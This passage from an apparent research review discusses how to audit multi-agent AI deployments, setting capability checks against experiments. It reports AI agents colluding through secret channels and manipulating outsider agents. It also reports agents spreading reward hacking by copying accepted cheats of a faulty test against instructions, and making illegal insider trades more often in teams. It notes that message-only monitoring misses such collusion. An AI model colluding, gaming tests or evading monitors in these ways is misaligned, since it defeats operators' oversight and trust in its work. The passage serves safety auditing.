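The researchers conclude that most models tend to collude even without being prompted to, but an advantage in 11 of 19 models is weak evidence for this. If the channel had no effect, random variation would still produce an advantage in about half the models, and the chance of seeing one in 11 or more would be about 32%. The chance of seeing one in 15 or more would be about 1%. The experiment also cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having an extra channel.

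A more useful result for operators is that agents' messages often don't match their actions. Some agents gained an advantage without sending suspicious messages. Others planned to collude but then often chose harmless actions, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". An operator who monitored only messages would miss the first group and might overreact to the second.

*Colosseum* also gives evidence that it matters who belongs to a group. In the hospital task, one agent, the provisioner, controls shared resources. When the researchers told colluding agents to benefit themselves without lowering the overall result, coalitions with the provisioner had an average regret of 0.02 to 0.08, compared with 0.20 to 0.32 for coalitions made up only of departments. An ability check could identify the provisioner as important in advance, but only the experiment shows how well real agents use that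 position.

In the ticket task, colluding agents also tried to persuade the others. The most consistently effective tactic was to present a poor choice as good for the other agent. A coalition may therefore change an outsider's ordinary routine by talking to it. If an auditor thinks this is likely, the arena should let the outsider act as the coalition wants.

### How cheating spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on how agents respond to one another's misconduct. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code could not pass it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or stop and report the problem.

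In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Other agents worked in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

A check of abilities would give the same verdict in all these conditions, because every agent can submit a cheat without help and is therefore a minimal harmful coalition by itself. The shared record greatly changed the agents' behavior but hardly changed their abilities.

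The record could help cheats spread by showing agents a method or by signalling permission, and Vaid finds evidence for both. Agents copied a cheat far more often when the record marked it as accepted, which suggests that they took the mark as permission. But in an experiment where an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. A cheat can therefore spread even after a reviewer rejects it, if the rejected work stays visible.

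Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This matters for any safeguard that relies on several agents being unlikely to misbehave at once. If one agent's misconduct makes its neighbours misbehave, the probability that a whole coalition misbehaves is much higher than the product of their individual rates.

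The effect did not appear with every model or problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All 3,055 agents in the large networks followed the rule on a second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks, so the results do not show how often such a chain would start in a real deployment.

*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference between single agents and teams in a simulation of insider trading. Across seven open-weight models, single agents made the illegal trade in 35.4% of runs and teams of three in 68.2%. Training on general examples of honesty reduced the rate for teams to 37%. An ability check would give the same verdict before and after this training, because the agents had the same information and could still make the trade.

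### Using both kinds of evidence

An experiment can show how often agents misbehave, what triggers it, and whether they find a plan that exists in theory. The definition of pooled ability assumes that they find such a plan and share all the necessary information, but real agents might fail at either. An ability check would flag the three agents in the one-try account even if they never worked out that they needed to combine their bits.

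A model check covers every strategy the arena allows, including ones that no tester has thought of and that current models cannot find. No number of experimental runs can do this. Even if Claude Opus 5.5's 84 honest runs were independent, they would be compatible with a cheating rate of up to about 3.5% at the usual 95% confidence level, and that limit would apply only to the situations Vaid tested. Tests can also miss a danger that appears only when the last member joins, as with the ten Readers.

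An operator can use the list of minimal harmful coalitions to decide what to test. In the five-agent deployment, for example, testers could place a malicious instruction in an email and see whether Mail, Files and Pay combine what they know. Testers also need to run the whole deployment, not just each minimal harmful coalition, with Report and Desk present and every agent reading what it would normally read. Adding an agent never reduces what a group can do by pooling its observations, but it can make the group behave better or worse. In one of Vaid's experiments, 54 of 84 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that had no label. When an honest teammate also posted a warning in the team chat, 18 of 84 did.
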